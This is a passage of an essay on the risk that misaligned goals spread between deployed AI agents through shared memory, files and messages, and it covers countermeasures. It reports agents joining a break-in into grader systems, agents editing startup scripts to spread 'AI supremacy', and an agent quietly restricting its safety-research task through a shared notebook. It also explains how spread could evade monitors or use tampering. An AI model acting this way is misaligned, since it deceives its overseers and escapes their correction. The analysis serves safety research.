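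The researchers had transcripts only from agents connected with the board or the attack, so they could not compare the groups. But they could follow the same agents over time. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% on 11 July, after one of them found a way into Hugging Face's systems. Prior interest in cheating can't explain such a sudden change by itself, but a new opportunity can, because agents that already wanted to learn about the grader now had somewhere to look.

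To tell whether the agents were persuaded to attack or only given the opportunity, someone would have to give the same discovery to an agent working alone in a sealed copy of the systems, with no sign that other agents were using it. If that agent attacked as readily as the agents on the board did, then the messages on the board had supplied little more than information.

The messages could still have influenced agents despite this selection. Anderson suggests that agents already inclined to cheat may have been easier to influence, because the group gave them a justification for what they were doing. In that case, the board did affect these agents, but it would affect ordinary agents less. Selection could also explain why no agent reported the attack, if the agents most likely to object seldom got far enough to see it.

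Anderson also distinguishes two ways a group can behave worse than one agent. Contact with the others might make each member more misaligned, or the members might stay much the same while the group as a whole does something worse. The attack had elements of the second. One agent found exposed passwords and posted them, others tried them, and others specialised in different parts of the break-in. Together they probably did far more damage than any of them could have done alone, so a modest change in each agent could look like a large one.

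Incident reports in general also have a selection effect, because they cover behavior that someone noticed. Grok's posts were public, and AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic. An agent that became slightly more concerned about animals after reading an essay would not trigger an alert, and neither would the many agents that read something persuasive and ignored it. Most investigators start from a harm and look for the text that preceded it. The Moltbook search partly avoided this bias by starting from attempts to spread an idea and tracking how far they got, and it was also the case where the least seemed to happen.

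## Arguments over whether harmful goals would spread during deployment

None of these incidents clearly involved a model that picked up a lasting harmful goal from text it read and then spread that goal to other copies of itself. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research argues in *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025) and *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (May 2026) that this could happen. He is mainly concerned with misaligned goals (those a model's developer would reject) and with agents that do much of the work inside an AI company.

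### Mallen's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. A harmful long-term goal may arise so rarely, or in such unusual situations, that tests before release miss it.
2. Such a goal gives the agent that holds it a reason to pass it on, because more agents would then work towards it.
3. Deployed agents share files, code, messages and web pages, so one agent can influence many others.
4. A model that starts out with good motives may therefore lose them during deployment, and tests before release can't rule this out.

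In Mallen's example, an AI dislikes how its company treats AI systems. It usually responds in trivial ways, but occasionally it leaves a note in its long-term memory urging later copies to care about AI welfare. The concern grows until the copies secretly corrupt the data used to train the next model. Mallen acknowledges that the motive might be justified.

Safety researchers have worried less about harmful goals spreading during deployment than about deceptive alignment, in which a model leaves training with a harmful goal and hides it. Such a model would have to hide its goal in nearly every test, whereas a model that acquired the goal after release would not. Mallen therefore considers spread during deployment the most plausible way for models to turn consistently against their developers in the near future. But in May he thought it quite unlikely, because models were unreliable and poor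 at stealth and long-term planning.

Testing could miss a harmful goal partly because developers test far fewer sessions than occur in ordinary use. If a goal arises in one session in a million, a developer that tests 10,000 sessions has about a 1% chance of seeing it, but 100 million sessions of ordinary use would produce about 100 cases. Tests have missed the worst behaviour before. In September 2026, Anthropic reviewed cybersecurity incidents involving its Claude models and judged the behaviour more serious than the milder forms it had described when releasing them. But the faults it identified were biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task, neither of which is a long-term goal.

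The idea that agents will promote the goals they hold has less support. The Gemini agents that took up AI supremacy did edit startup scripts so that the text would reappear. In the paired meetings, however, many agents carrying a message failed to pass it on, even though it included a request to do so.

The claim about shared routes is the best supported. Mallen cites Grok's "MechaHitler" episode, but this is a weak example because Grok 4 picked up a false belief about its name from the web. In an episode at Anthropic that is closer to what he has in mind, agents doing safety research were looking for new kinds of training data that make models misaligned. According to *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026), one agent accepted that the research was legitimate but was uneasy that the task amounted to helping models evade safety monitoring. It decided to refine existing methods instead of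 looking for new ones, and recorded this in a shared notebook. Later agents did the same. The automated scores looked normal, and it took three days for someone to notice the slow progress and read the notebook.

The later agents may have read the note as project policy. They may also have shared the first agent's scruples, in which case some would have made the same decision without the note. Either way, several agents were working under a restriction that no human had set.

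### Selection in training and in deployment

A harmful goal also has to compete with everything else that agents write down. A critic commenting on Mallen's 2025 essay doubted that such a goal would do well. The critic argued that training already selects among a model's tendencies, and that whatever makes scheming (secretly pursuing a goal the developer would reject) unlikely to arise in training should also make it unlikely to arise from text memories. On this view, if training has not produced a power-seeking model, the model's own notes are very unlikely to produce one.

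The critic also argued that selecting memories for longer-term results allows fewer rounds of selection. A company that kept the memories with the best results after six months would get two rounds a year, while one that judged them after every hour-long task could get thousands. Short-term tricks would therefore have many more chances to improve than long-term plans. The critic expected sloppy work and cheating to spread before any desire for power did.

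Mallen answered that long-term goals are more natural in deployment than in training. Almost nothing a model does in a training exercise matters once the exercise ends, but a deployed agent's work remains and later copies can build on it. For example, an agent asked to make progress on supervising AI systems might notice a way to cheat. If it works honestly, selection may favour a copy that cheats, so it has a reason to protect its aim. Mallen added that a model trained to score well on its current task may not care whether its notes spread. The first motive for exploiting shared memory might therefore be a long-term goal, which would persist because the model that held it tried to preserve it.

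The critic accepted the point about long-term thinking but replied that a note would also have to turn it into scheming. The critic doubted that even a deliberate search could find a note that did this to a model with weights as benign as those of Claude or GPT. Mallen agreed that good training reduces the danger but thought it was still no smaller than the danger of scheming that begins in training.

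Later experiments mostly support the critic. As the critic had predicted, cheating spread far more easily than AI supremacy, which spread only among some models, whose agents were mostly open about it. The best evidence for Mallen comes from Das and colleagues, who got even some Claude agents to save a harmful goal for later agents. But they did so through the system prompt, and a document that an agent happens to read would not normally end up there.

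### Do harmful ideas have a handicap?

Harmful ideas differ greatly in how readily agents copy them. A cheat helps an agent pass its test, so the cheat's content bias B is positive. The idea of AI supremacy doesn't help an agent with its task, and training has taught most models to reject it, so its B is probably negative in those models.

When B is negative, the tipping point p* = (1 − B/D)/2 is above one half. If B is −0.1 and the conformist bias D is 0.3, p* is two thirds. A goal held by 60% of agents then falls to 59.0% in the next round, while one held by 70% rises only to 70.4%. A goal that starts in a single agent has almost no chance of spreading, because B and conformity both reduce its share. If B is −D or lower, the goal shrinks from any starting share below 100%.

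The majority's pull was stronger than this in De Marzo and colleagues' groups. But by their formula, even a group with a β of 3.5 can't get stuck on a goal that each agent would reject more than about 97% of the time when the others were evenly split. A model that rejected a plainly harmful goal 99% of the time would exceed that threshold. Disguised goals are more dangerous, since Claude Haiku spread harmful actions once the message gave an innocent reason for them.

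An agent could make up for a low success rate in spreading its goal by trying to reach more agents. If 1% of contacts succeed, each agent with the goal has to reach more than 100 others for the number of agents with the goal to grow. A note in a file that 1,000 agents load would convert about ten of them. Those ten would then need access to other files to spread the goal further, because most readers of the original file would already have rejected it.

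Mallen also describes how a goal could spread without persuasion. An agent could break into the company's systems and change the instructions that other copies receive, or interfere with the computers that run them. The copying equations don't apply here, because the other agents never choose whether to adopt the goal. If an agent could alter the instructions of 70% of the others, it would push the goal past the two-thirds tipping point in one step. The handicap is therefore good protection against goals that spread by persuasion, but preventing tampering requires computer security.

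### Would anyone notice?

Anthropic considered whether harmful goals could spread in its *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). It argued that the channels its agents can use, such as shared code and internal messages, carry text that employees or monitoring software can check. If a large piece of harmful text reached hundreds of copies of the model over a few days, somebody would probably notice it. The first attempt might also fail to spread and still be detected. Anthropic thought that planning around its monitors would take more care and strategic skill than Mythos Preview usually showed. It rated the risk of spread over the open internet as low because the model was not widely deployed, a reason that would not apply to a model on general release.

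The argument about hundreds of copies depends on how recognisable the text is. If 300 sessions contain it and each has a 2% chance of alerting someone, the chance that nobody notices is about 0.2%. If the text looks ordinary and each session has only a 0.1% chance of alerting someone, the chance that nobody notices rises to 74%.

The events of the summer suggest that people often don't read the text available to them. OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and the notebook at Anthropic went unread for three days. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), adds that models in an Anthropic evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three cases. Anthropic found out only when it searched its records after the OpenAI incident. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's monitoring software covers much but not all of its agents'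 work, and researchers read about 50 of the most suspicious records a week.

Mallen largely agreed with Anthropic that Mythos Preview was too poor at secret planning to spread a goal unnoticed, but he expected this to change soon. In August, Anthropic still thought its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Mowshowitz thinks this is probably true for now, though he notes that the tests supporting it would be less reliable if the models knew they were being tested.

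Mallen argues that the absence of this problem in earlier deployments is weak evidence about later ones when each model is more capable than the last. He also thinks early, clumsy attempts might not provide a warning, because an agent without a good opportunity may not try at all. Attempts could therefore be concentrated where they are likely to succeed.

Another reply is that a model forgets everything when its session ends. Mallen answers that changing what later copies read would be enough to spread harmful goals. Resets therefore offer little protection unless they also cover the files that agents load automatically.

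### What company risk reports cover

Mallen called Anthropic's April analysis largely good but complained that the company did not return to it in its overall assessment. Anthropic had listed six pathways to serious harm but had not included the spread of harmful goals from one copy of a model to another. Mallen proposed adding this pathway and discussing whether a model's motives would stay the same throughout deployment. The table combines his survey of other companies' reports with two later documents.

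| Document | Treatment of spread between running copies |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview report, April 2026 | A separate section, but no pathway |
| Anthropic, company risk report, August 2026 | Not among the eight pathways |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 system card | No explicit discussion |
| OpenAI, report on the July 2026 incident | Lists agents adopting one another's goals as a pattern of misbehaviour |
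| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 system card | No substantive analysis of loss of control |
| Meta, Muse Spark report | Assesses loss of control overall, without mentioning spread |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 model card | No substantive analysis of loss of control |

In late summer 2026, *Towards deployment-time misalignment continuation evals*, an essay by a research fellow working with UK AISI, found that frontier companies rarely covered the spread of harmful goals during deployment in their risk reports. Google DeepMind had acknowledged a related concern, "goal drift", in a separate paper on its safety approach. OpenAI had addressed the problem in an account of an incident after it happened, rather than in a risk assessment before a release.

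Anthropic's August report touches on this issue when it defines misalignment, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, as a property of "a specific computation performed by a model in a given context". Under this definition, a model can be aligned in one session and misaligned in the next. Anthropic treats total risk as the sum of the expected harm from all such computations. The sum is still correct if misalignment spreads, but the chance that one session goes wrong then depends on what other sessions have written, and tests that start with clean files would underestimate that chance. The report also describes the notebook episode, which Anthropic classed as a partial refusal to do safety work.

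### Gradual drift through memory

Values could also change without any agent trying to spread them. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that uses long-term memory to work on research for months. Its attitudes shift as its memory grows, sometimes for no reason it can identify. Developers correct the changes they detect, so the ones that remain are increasingly those they can't detect.

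The essay compares alignment to the heat in a warm pot, which random motion disperses unless someone keeps supplying energy. Clymer and colleagues also explain that the comparison is flawed because a model that is misaligned but appears well behaved is in a very specific state too. Random changes should therefore not lead there unless such states far outnumber aligned ones, and nobody has shown that they do.

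One simulation began with 10,000 aligned agents, each with its own probability of drifting at every step. Developers could detect misalignment in only some agents, and they replaced those they caught with new aligned agents whose traits came from the current population. Agents that drifted quickly were soon caught, leaving those that drifted slowly. The aligned share therefore fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, dropping by about the same amount each time the number of steps doubled. If it dropped five percentage points per doubling, for example, it would lose five points between steps 10 and 20 and another five between steps 640 and 1,280. The speed of the decline depended heavily on how many of the original agents drifted slowly.

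Clymer and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is probably wrong or will not matter in practice. They note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had no training in harmlessness or honesty, still reasoned in mostly benign ways. In their small experiment, further training on neutral instructions hardly changed how often Llama 3 70B chose illegal ways to gain power. GPT-4o mini chose them more often at first and then less often.

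The theory of iterated learning gives another reason to doubt the comparison with heat when an agent's memories are text. Because the model's weights stay fixed, repeated rewriting should pull the agent's notes towards the model's prior rather than in random directions. Whether that pull is benign depends on how the model was trained.

### Revising values by reflection

A model might also change its values deliberately. Clymer and colleagues' imaginary agent sometimes thinks about moral philosophy and decides to revise its values. Mallen suggests, more tentatively, that capable models may arrive at ambitious goals by reflecting on what they want to achieve.

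Goals that models reach through their own reasoning would be harder to prevent than copied ones. If the reasoning follows naturally from a model's training, many copies could reach the same conclusion without communicating, and a copy whose memory had been wiped could reach it again. Such goals would also be harder to judge, because people improve their values by reflection too. Discussing the notebook episode, Mowshowitz asks whether developers would want a model to feel no reluctance about inventing new ways to make models misaligned. He objects less to the agents' reluctance than to their failure to refuse openly.

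There is little direct evidence on whether deployed models acquire new values. The agents in *MicroVerse* added moral limits to their profiles when they reflected, but the prompt may have encouraged this. Reflection can also reveal what an existing value implies. An agent that already cares about animals might decide against glue traps the first time it considers them, without acquiring a new value.

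Researchers could help distinguish the cases by having 100 fresh copies of a model reflect on the same question, with no access to each other's notes. If 95 reached the same conclusion, it would be largely a product of their training, and tests before release could reveal it. If only five did, chance would have played a large part, and saved notes would matter much more because they could spread the conclusion to copies that would not otherwise have reached it.

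### Proposed responses

Mallen recommends repeating alignment tests during deployment. A developer can't fully reproduce months of accumulated memories before release, so some changes can be found only as they happen. A reader of his May essay similarly argued that behaviour changes over time, so one early measurement can't describe it. Random checks are better at finding a goal that has spread than one that has just appeared. A check of 3,000 sessions has a 95% chance of including at least one affected session if one in 1,000 is affected, but only a 0.3% chance if one in a million is. Repeated testing also requires staff who may already be working on the next model.

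Developers can also review memory files, which is easier if the memory is ordinary text. They could ask the model to look for signs that an idea is spreading, but a copy that had adopted the idea might not report it. Mallen therefore suggests a monitor that doesn't share the other agents' memories, although it might then lack the background to recognise a bad action. Periodic resets and separate memories for different groups of agents would limit how far an idea could spread, but the agents could then learn less from each other.

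According to *Towards deployment-time misalignment continuation evals*, one reason for optimism is that harmful goals would have to spread through channels that people can observe. But monitoring all of these channels would be expensive and could invade users' privacy. The essay also warns that a harmful plan might be divided into steps that each look innocent.

Training a more stable character would protect agents even where nobody is monitoring them. Papadopoulos and colleagues succeeded with a warning they put in character files, which suggests that agents can learn to refuse explicit requests to spread something. Stability against ordinary arguments is harder to get right, because it can also make a model ignore good corrections and keep any bad values it learned in training.
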